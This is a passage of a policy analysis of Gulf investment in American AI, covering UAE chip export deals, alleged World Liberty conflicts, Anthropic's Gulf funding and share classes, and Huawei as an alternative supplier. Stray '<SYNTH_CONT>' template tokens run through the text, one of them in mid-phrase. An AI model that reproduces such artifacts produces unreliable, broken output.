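These add up to about $77 billion, or 5.5% of the pledge. The total overstates Emirati money because other investors and lenders supplied part of it. It also leaves out some UAE investments: MGX's Anthropic shares, its 15% of TikTok's American business, a Texas gas investment and whatever ADIA has bought on the stock market. The ADQ figure comes from UAE Preferred's *UAE Commits $1.4 Trillion to Transform US AI and Energy Future* (2025), and the Crusoe figure comes from the same site.

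The official totals are little help in measuring Gulf investment in the United States. The White House fact sheet of May 2025 announced "over $200 billion" of new deals with the UAE, but this includes $14.5 billion that Etihad Airways will spend on Boeing aircraft, which is a purchase rather than an investment. It also includes $60 billion for three American oil companies to work with Adnoc on production largely in Abu Dhabi, so much of that investment goes from the United States to the UAE.

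Even the amount the UAE has already invested in the United States is unclear. The fact sheet put Emirati direct investment at $35 billion in 2023, while the July 2026 export rule in the Federal Register puts direct investment at "over $1 trillion". Direct investment normally means owning at least 10% of a company. The larger figure probably also includes smaller shareholdings, bonds and property, as the president of the US-UAE Business Council seemed to do when he told The National (2025) that the UAE already had $1 trillion invested.

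The UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge is a weak thing to trade chips for. If the broader definition also applies to the pledge, ADIA could count American shares it would have bought anyway. And because the UAE has not broken the total down into projects, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it is behind schedule.

### What each side gave in July 2026

After the war with Iran began and before the July rule, Emirati officials took another argument directly to the White House. They cited India, which had gained better trading status after becoming a major defence partner of the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* takes this account from The Wall Street Journal. The UAE had held the same defence title since 2024.

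The United States gave G42, the Emirati government and eight American companies access to chips in the UAE without licences. In return, it got mostly support the UAE had already given and investments it had already promised. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the new status was granted in recognition of Emirati support in the war, and the UAE had "reaffirmed" its investment commitments. The UAE had promised the matching investments in May 2025, though the Jerusalem Post presents them as its side of the exchange.

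As a trade of chips for investment, the July exchange gave Washington less than the October 2025 licences had, because G42 no longer has to show a plan before it receives the next shipment. Just Security also found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on China or Russia. Rewarding a wartime ally can still be sensible policy, and Freifeld noted the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

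In the only new promise, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. The rule sets a date for this change but doesn't define it, and talks with possible buyers were still preliminary in September. Mohammed Soliman, who works on AI infrastructure at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that G42 would keep its access to chips through a possible American majority.

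Majority American ownership of G42 could give US authorities more power over the company, since directors and managers in the United States must answer subpoenas and obey American sanctions. The extent of that power would depend on voting rights. If Americans bought 60% of the shares but Abu Dhabi kept the other 40% in a special class with ten votes each, Abu Dhabi would have 87% of the votes. The campus would also remain on Emirati soil.

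A sale would also bring money to Abu Dhabi, because American buyers would pay either G42 or its present owners. The American shareholders would have a strong interest in keeping G42's chip supply open, so a later administration that wanted to restrict it would face opposition from American investors as well as a foreign government.

Humain seems to want a similar arrangement, and Soliman thought it was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for one. But the investor that arrived that autumn was Aramco, so Humain is no closer to American ownership.

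### The case for the bargains

Supporters of the Gulf deals believe that the country whose chips and software fill the world's data centres will have lasting influence over everyone who uses them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in a post that the deals would "help lock in the American tech stack" (quoted in The National, *Trump AI diplomacy*, 2025). The stack is the chips, cloud services and models that work together. A company that has written its programs for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud would find it expensive to move to Huawei.

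They also argue that refusal would help China. Sacks argues that Biden's restrictions pushed Gulf states towards Beijing and that Trump's policy keeps China out of the region. Supporters of the 2024 G42 deal had made much the same argument, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Soliman also thinks that whoever has the most computing power will lead in AI, so the United States should add capacity abroad as well as at home, and Gulf sites could serve customers in Asia and Africa. Gulf investors would help pay for the capacity in both places.

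The lock-in argument is the most convincing of these, especially where American companies run the machines. It is weaker for G42's own chips, because G42 decides which customers and models use them. The argument about China depends on how good China's offer was. Huawei had offered Emirati customers a few thousand older-model chips and remote access to better ones in China, with little success by July 2025. Some Trump officials concluded that Huawei could not compete, and if they were right, Washington could have asked for more in return.

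Soliman also wanted the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements and a delivery timetable so that companies could plan. The July rule gave the listed companies certainty by dropping the licences, but the requirements attached to those licences are still unpublished.

### The critics' case

Critics think the United States gave up something lasting for promises it cannot enforce. Georgia Adamson warned of this in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (2025), before the framework existed. In an article quoted by The National (2025), Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called the plan to move so many data centres to the Gulf "a major unforced error" that would be hard to reverse.

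Some administration officials also had doubts, according to the Bloomberg report. They felt that the United States had got too little, particularly on China, for raising the limit from 100,000 chips a year to 500,000, and that the security conditions lacked detail.

The July rule drew a further complaint, about oversight, from Senator Elizabeth Warren. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she pointed out that the UAE, unlike every other country in its new category, belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls. She also cited a Politico report that the White House had overruled warnings from career staff.

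In a letter, House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked what the UAE had changed in its conduct to stop being a proliferation concern, and requested the text of any agreements (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, 2026). The question is fair, because the Commerce Department's announcement credits the UAE with a commitment to prevent diversion but names no new measure. However, the letter wrongly suggests that the UAE's old categories carried an arms embargo.

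Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not prove that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. He seems right, because the two have little to do with each other.

The critics predict that other governments will demand the same terms. The UAE's own lobbying supports this prediction, since the UAE cited India's treatment to argue for its own.

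### World Liberty and Binance

Some critics suspect that private payments involving World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, influenced the bargains. Donald Trump and his sons launched the company in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff and his sons. Witkoff later became Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that investors tied to Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The public had not known of the purchase. Senate Banking Democrats, drawing on that report, put the first payments at at least $187 million to Trump family entities and $31 million to the Witkoff family. Two G42 directors, Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board.

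A second deal followed in May 2025, when World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer puts the dollars it receives in safe investments and earns the interest.

So the $2 billion belonged to Binance, and World Liberty gained from the interest as long as Binance held the tokens. At 4%, the interest would be $80 million a year, and the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it, according to a Bloomberg estimate in the Senate Democrats' report. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025.

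Critics allege that these deals bought favours. Kamlager-Dove said that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren said that Trump had gained $263 million from the World Liberty deal. The Senate Democrats also list Trump's pardon of Binance's founder and the end of a regulator's lawsuit against Binance among the decisions that helped Emirati interests.

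The White House denies any conflict. Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage, according to a statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July 2026 that he had not discussed Emirati export rules with World Liberty or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove's letter, he did not answer when asked whether the Commerce Secretary had done so.

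No public evidence shows that anyone exchanged a chip approval for a payment. Humain got the same 35,000 chips on the same day as G42, although no Saudi purchase of a similar stake in World Liberty has come to light, which counts against such an exchange. However, only the UAE received the July upgrade. Its help in the war, the money, or both could explain that. Whatever the motive, a president whose family earned millions from the other side's chief negotiator had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, even though his children managed the assets.

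### What a later administration or Congress could undo

The Commerce Department could undo the July rule as quickly as it issued it, by removing companies from the approved-entity list or putting the UAE back in its old category. But the chips already in Abu Dhabi would stay there, and a finished data centre is hard to move, which is why critics can call the bargain both vulnerable and hard to reverse.

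The Congress elected in November 2026, which meets in January 2027, has several tools, most of them weak against this particular rule.

- A joint resolution could cancel the rule. Warren has introduced one against a different rule from the same bureau, as PolicyRisk's *A joint resolution providing for congressional disapproval* records. The law gives such resolutions a fast procedure for a limited time, and a rule from July 2026 may be too old to qualify in the new Congress. Trump could also veto the resolution, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers.
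- A simple resolution can only state an opinion. US Senate's *S. Res. 598* (2026), which Warren introduced in February 2026 with three other Democrats, condemned the chip exports to the UAE and called for their reversal. The Senate sent it to committee.
- The AI Overwatch Act, a Republican bill, would give two committees 30 days to review certain chip licences and let Congress block them, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Its target is China. Even a version that covered the Gulf would do nothing about G42 unless it also restored the licence requirement, because there is no licence to block.

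Congress already has a comparable power over arms sales, but its record there is not encouraging for critics. In June 2025 the Senate rejected Senator Chris Murphy's motion to force a vote on blocking a sale to the UAE (Congressional Record, *Motion to Discharge--S.J. Res. 54*, 2025).

Investigations may matter more, because a party with a majority in either chamber can subpoena the agreements and the staff warnings. Warren and Meeks wrote their letters as senior members of a minority, so the Commerce Secretary could ignore them. Publishing the terms would at least let outsiders compare promised investment with actual investment. Congress could also write licence conditions into a defence spending bill, which is harder for a president to veto.

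All of these powers weaken as chips arrive. Suppose G42 wants 100,000 chips a year for five years. If the Commerce Department approves them one year at a time, it still controls 400,000 after the first delivery and can ask for proof of investment before the second. If it approves everything at once and a new administration takes over after three years, 300,000 chips are already running and only 200,000 are left to bargain with.

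The timing of the pledges makes this worse for the United States. The chips were to arrive over about five years and the investment over ten. Trump's term ends in January 2029, less than four years after the pledge. Abu Dhabi could take most of its chips early and then invest less than it promised. The next president could then cut off new chips, but that would also hurt Microsoft, OpenAI and the other American companies that had built in the UAE.

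The United States regains leverage as G42's chips become outdated and the company wants new ones. A future administration could then set the conditions that this one left out, if the best chips still come from American companies.

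## Whether each side could replace the other: Gulf money and American chips

A threat to withhold something is weaker when the other side has other sources. Gulf governments can withhold money, which American developers might raise elsewhere, and Washington can withhold chips, which Gulf campuses might get from China. American developers have much better alternatives than the Gulf campuses do.

### The Gulf share of AI investment

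Gulf investors rarely publish what they pay, so any estimate of their share must start from a few disclosed or reported sums. The figures given earlier imply these shares for 2026.

| Round or listing | Total | Known or estimated Gulf part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, January | $20 billion | $3 billion from Humain; MGX and Qatar undisclosed | At least 15% |
| Anthropic, February | $30 billion | Less than $1 billion from MGX; Qatar undisclosed | Under 3.3% for MGX |
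| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | Probably $1 billion to $2 billion from MGX | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| SpaceX listing, June | $75 billion | $1 billion to $5 billion ordered by PIF | 1.3% to 6.7%, if PIF got all it ordered |

AI companies as a whole had raised $416.6 billion by mid-2026, almost twice the total for all of 2025, according to Dealroom figures in Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). MGX's planned $10 billion a year comes to $5 billion for half a year:

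$5 billion ÷ $416.6 billion = 1.2%

Humain's $3 billion raises the share to 1.9%. If Qatar, Mubadala and the other Gulf funds together invested as much again, it would be 3.8%.

The five biggest Gulf spenders invested almost $26 billion across all industries between March and May. At that pace they would invest $52 billion in half a year. If all of it went to AI companies, it would be 12.5% of the AI total, which is a generous upper limit. Much of the money went elsewhere, so 2% to 4% seems more likely.

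That estimate could be too high, because MGX's $10 billion also has to pay for data centres, which Dealroom may not count. *A look at MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment vehicle*, a Ben's Bites newsletter summary of a Bloomberg report, also gives the $10 billion as a maximum. But one large undisclosed purchase could add a percentage point to the estimate.

### Anthropic's changing policy on Gulf money

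Anthropic is the best test of whether a developer can do without Gulf money, because it tried to for a while. In early 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers. Its executives cited national security, according to one source in a CNBC report republished as Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024). Anthropic was not running the sale, but its founders had the right to reject buyers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* explains.

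Anthropic lost no money by refusing the Saudis, because the proceeds were going to FTX's customers. The refusal did not extend to Abu Dhabi. The cryptocurrency news site CoinGape reported that Abu Dhabi's Mubadala was still a possible buyer, and court filings that March showed FTX's administrators selling about $500 million of the shares to ATIC Third International Investment, a Mubadala company.

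In July 2025 Anthropic faced a harder choice, because this time it wanted the money for itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message leaked to Wired that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of that money Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with the leading developers. He was unhappy that dictators would profit, but thought it impractical to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from it.

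Amodei wanted purely financial investments that gave the investor no control, and he still opposed large training sites in the Gulf because they would put part of AI's supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments. He saw some danger even in such a stake, because a company that hopes an investor will join its next round may find it harder to refuse that investor's other requests.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round later that year, according to EnterpriseAM, and MGX co-led the $30 billion round in February 2026.

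In hindsight, Amodei overestimated how much Anthropic would need the Gulf. By October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of its listing documents. If MGX and Qatar had together supplied $5 billion, that would be 3.5% of the money raised. His argument was more reasonable when he made it, because investors then valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion, less than the sum he thought was available in the Middle East.

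The stock market listing made individual investors even easier to replace. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News. Real demand was probably lower, because investors often order more than they want, expecting to receive less. The listing initially raised about $81 billion. Extra shares for the underwriters and a separate $26 billion sale to seven technology companies, none of them from the Gulf, brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

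*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs and payments to selling shareholders. Together with the earlier $131 billion, that is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year from October 2026. Its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, so Anthropic may well need investors again, but it can now sell shares to anyone on the stock market.

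### How small purchases could produce a $20 billion gain

MGX's reported purchases seem too small to explain its unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic. If the whole gain had come from the February round, MGX would have needed to invest at least $5.5 billion, more than 18% of the round.

The FTX shares could explain most of the difference. CoinGape put Anthropic's valuation at $18.4 billion at the time of that sale, and the valuation was about 95 times higher at the end of the first day of trading. Early shareholders gained less because every issue of new shares reduced their percentage of the company. If their percentage had fallen by two-thirds, $500 million of FTX shares would have grown to about $16 billion. Adding a gain of up to $3 billion on the February purchase brings the total close to $20 billion.

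This assumes Mubadala passed the shares to MGX, the firm it co-founded, which is unconfirmed. Other evidence points to an early purchase. Bloomberg described the February investment as "adding to its commitment", and an MGX spokesperson said buying over several rounds had kept the average entry valuation attractive, according to Varghese. However, EnterpriseAM believed Qatar's fund had been Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer until then, so even specialist reporters could not tell who held shares.

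If the early purchase explains MGX's gain, Anthropic never received most of that amount. The $500 million went to FTX's creditors, and the rest of the gain came from other investors bidding up the price.

### What votes an outside shareholder gets

Anthropic separates votes from profits by issuing several classes of shares, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
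|---|---|---|---|
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| A | Public investors | Share the other 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |

According to Zinner, the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. The founders can therefore outvote all class A shareholders combined, even on those three seats.

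MGX's own vote is small. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of Anthropic and that Google held another 13.4%. That implies Anthropic had about 13.3 billion shares, of which at most 9.6 billion can vote. If MGX's stake was worth $27 billion at the first day's close, as in the earlier example, it had about 278 million shares. Assuming they are all class A, they carry roughly 1.5% of the general vote.

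Shareholders can also try to persuade a company. In March 2026 the US government moved to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of the company's models. Fortune (2026) spoke to six investors and found them divided over how Anthropic should respond, though the magazine thought their private lobbying could affect the outcome. MGX's view is not public. A Gulf investor that wanted to change Anthropic's policy would have had to compete with shareholders who wanted something else.

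Suppliers probably have more influence than any of these shareholders. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, and about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, Lichtenberg reports. No Gulf investor is known to have a comparable contract with Anthropic.

OpenAI and xAI are in a different position because they plan to use campuses in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia. A landlord that controls the building and the electricity could put more pressure on a developer than a 1% shareholder. Amodei's distinction between accepting Gulf shareholders and training models in the Gulf therefore makes sense, even to someone who dislikes both.

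### Where Gulf money is harder to replace

Of the three developers, xAI relied most on the Gulf, at least in early 2026. Humain alone supplied $3 billion of its $20 billion January round, or 15%, and the Gulf's share of the equity was even higher if part of the round was debt. xAI could have replaced the $3 billion, but for most technology companies that amount would be a large funding round in itself.

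That dependence fell once xAI joined SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Humain's $3 billion is 4% of that. Humain's 500 megawatts of planned computing for xAI may now be worth more to Musk's company than the money, because American sites with enough electricity are scarce.

Gulf equity funds more spending in data-centre ventures because lenders add debt to it. A dollar that MGX invests in OpenAI gives OpenAI a dollar to spend, but the same dollar could support $3.33 of construction in the AI Infrastructure Partnership, where debt could cover 70% of the cost. If MGX supplied a quarter of the partnership's planned $30 billion in equity, its $7.5 billion would support $25 billion of data centres.

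BlackRock could seek that equity from pension funds and insurers, so the American projects would probably be delayed more often than cancelled. The planned French campuses would have more trouble. At $40 billion a gigawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost $120 billion, far more than Mistral could raise by itself. France's state investment bank might find a replacement for a few billion dollars of Emirati money, but if MGX had promised to fund a large part of the project, its withdrawal would probably shrink the plan to a fraction of its size.

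### Whether Chinese chips could replace American ones

The Gulf states cannot escape American controls by switching from one American supplier to another. AMD, Cerebras and Nvidia all need the same permission to export comparable chips. China is the only other country with a large AI chip industry of its own, and Huawei is its leading designer.

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, performed about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, less than a third of the around 2,500 trillion that Nvidia's GB300 performs. Huawei compensated by linking more chips together. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time, but used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. On those figures, a 5-gigawatt campus of Huawei chips would provide about as much computing as a 2.2-gigawatt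 campus of Nvidia chips.

Abu Dhabi has plenty of energy and might accept that. Supply is a bigger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. That many Ascend chips would provide roughly the computing power of 62,000 GB300s, fewer than the 70,000 needed for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE.

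Kessler had an interest in showing that export controls were working, and some private estimates were several times higher than his. But even 800,000 Ascend chips would match only about 250,000 GB300s, one-seventh of what the full campus would need. Huawei planned faster chips and higher output for 2026, but Nvidia's chips have also improved. Chinese developers would want most of any increase in Huawei's output, so to supply the Gulf, Beijing would have to put customers there ahead of its own industry.

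Buying from Huawei could also cost a Gulf company much of its American business. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere might break US export law, because they were probably made with American technology without permission. If G42 filled a data centre with them, the US government could remove it from the approved-entity list and refuse it further licences. Abu Dhabi would then have to rely on weaker chips in limited supply, and OpenAI and Oracle, which are to run Stargate UAE, would be unlikely to stay.

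Using Huawei equipment could also hurt Gulf investments in the United States, because an investor that knowingly used it would be ineligible for the proposed fast track for CFIUS reviews. A fund with $20 billion of gains in one American developer therefore has a reason to avoid Huawei equipment.

The Chinese option still has some bargaining value. A Gulf government could use a small number of Huawei chips for services it never wants Washington to be able to shut off. It could also hint at a larger purchase and hope American officials believed it. Saudi Arabia could make that threat more convincingly than the UAE because it has less to lose, with permission for only 35,000 advanced chips and no place on an approved-entity list. But Huawei would have to deliver the chips, and Humain's American customers could still leave.

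If Washington stopped new chip sales, the Gulf states would have some time to adjust. The chips already delivered would keep working for several years, and Chinese manufacturers might catch up in the meantime.

### Chinese models and European partners

American models are easier to replace than American chips. Some Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi can download a model and run it on its own machines. Nobody can then withdraw it. Foreign users of Anthropic's two best models lost access to them in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one part of a hedge for countries without a leading developer.

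Chinese open models are a weaker but usable substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Models had to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The test measured only hacking, so the gap in ordinary office work could be larger or smaller. Kimi K3 would also need a data centre full of chips, so a Gulf buyer would still need the export licence.

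Gulf investors can also hedge by investing in Europe. Just Security interpreted MGX's expansion with Mistral near Paris, and Saudi Aramco's investment in the French quantum computing company Pasqal, as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. That interpretation is fair for AI models, because Mistral could supply Abu Dhabi with models that Washington has less power to withdraw.

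Nvidia is a partner in the French campus, and no European company sells rival chips at a comparable scale. Pasqal's quantum computers cannot replace Nvidia's chips because they do a different kind of calculation. France's advantage for MGX is its export status, which lets American chips arrive there without a licence. MGX can own part of a large AI site in France, but Mistral gets priority access to the computing power and the French government has authority over the site.

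### Where blocked money would go

If BIS blocked chip exports to Abu Dhabi's campus, Abu Dhabi could easily invest the money it saved abroad. If four of the five gigawatts were never built, it would save $48 billion, assuming a gigawatt costs $40 billion and Abu Dhabi pays 30% of that, with customers supplying the chips. Over five years, that is $9.6 billion a year, almost enough to double MGX's planned spending on deals. AI companies were raising money at a rate of $833 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so they could absorb the extra without difficulty.

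Stopping the campus would mainly change where AI computing happens and who controls the site, since the chips would probably go to American or European buyers instead. That might satisfy a government worried about security in Abu Dhabi, but not one that wanted to slow AI.

Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund already invests heavily in data infrastructure overseas while Kuwaiti AI companies struggle at home, according to an article in Just Security. The article says foreign investments will probably keep looking more attractive than domestic ones while the war with Iran continues. Some Emirati money may therefore also leave without any new restriction.

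Not all of the $48 billion would go to American data centres instead. Abu Dhabi wants the campus partly for its own economy, and a stake in a Texas data centre would not train Emirati engineers or keep government data in the country. Some of the money would probably pay for other projects at home unrelated to AI.

If CFIUS kept MGX out of private funding rounds, MGX could still buy ordinary shares of Anthropic or SpaceX on the stock market, lend to data-centre companies or invest more in Europe. The developers would not receive money from stock-market purchases, but they have shown that they can raise it elsewhere. Putting the blocked money into Abu Dhabi's campus would do little to speed it up, because the campus has been short of chips, and more cash would not fix that.

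Restricting Saudi shareholdings might lead to larger data centre campuses in Saudi Arabia. Humain needs at least $36 billion for its 2030 target and has arranged only a small part of it, so PIF could use money it was unable to invest in America to build data centres at home. Washington would then have to use chip licences to prevent that expansion.
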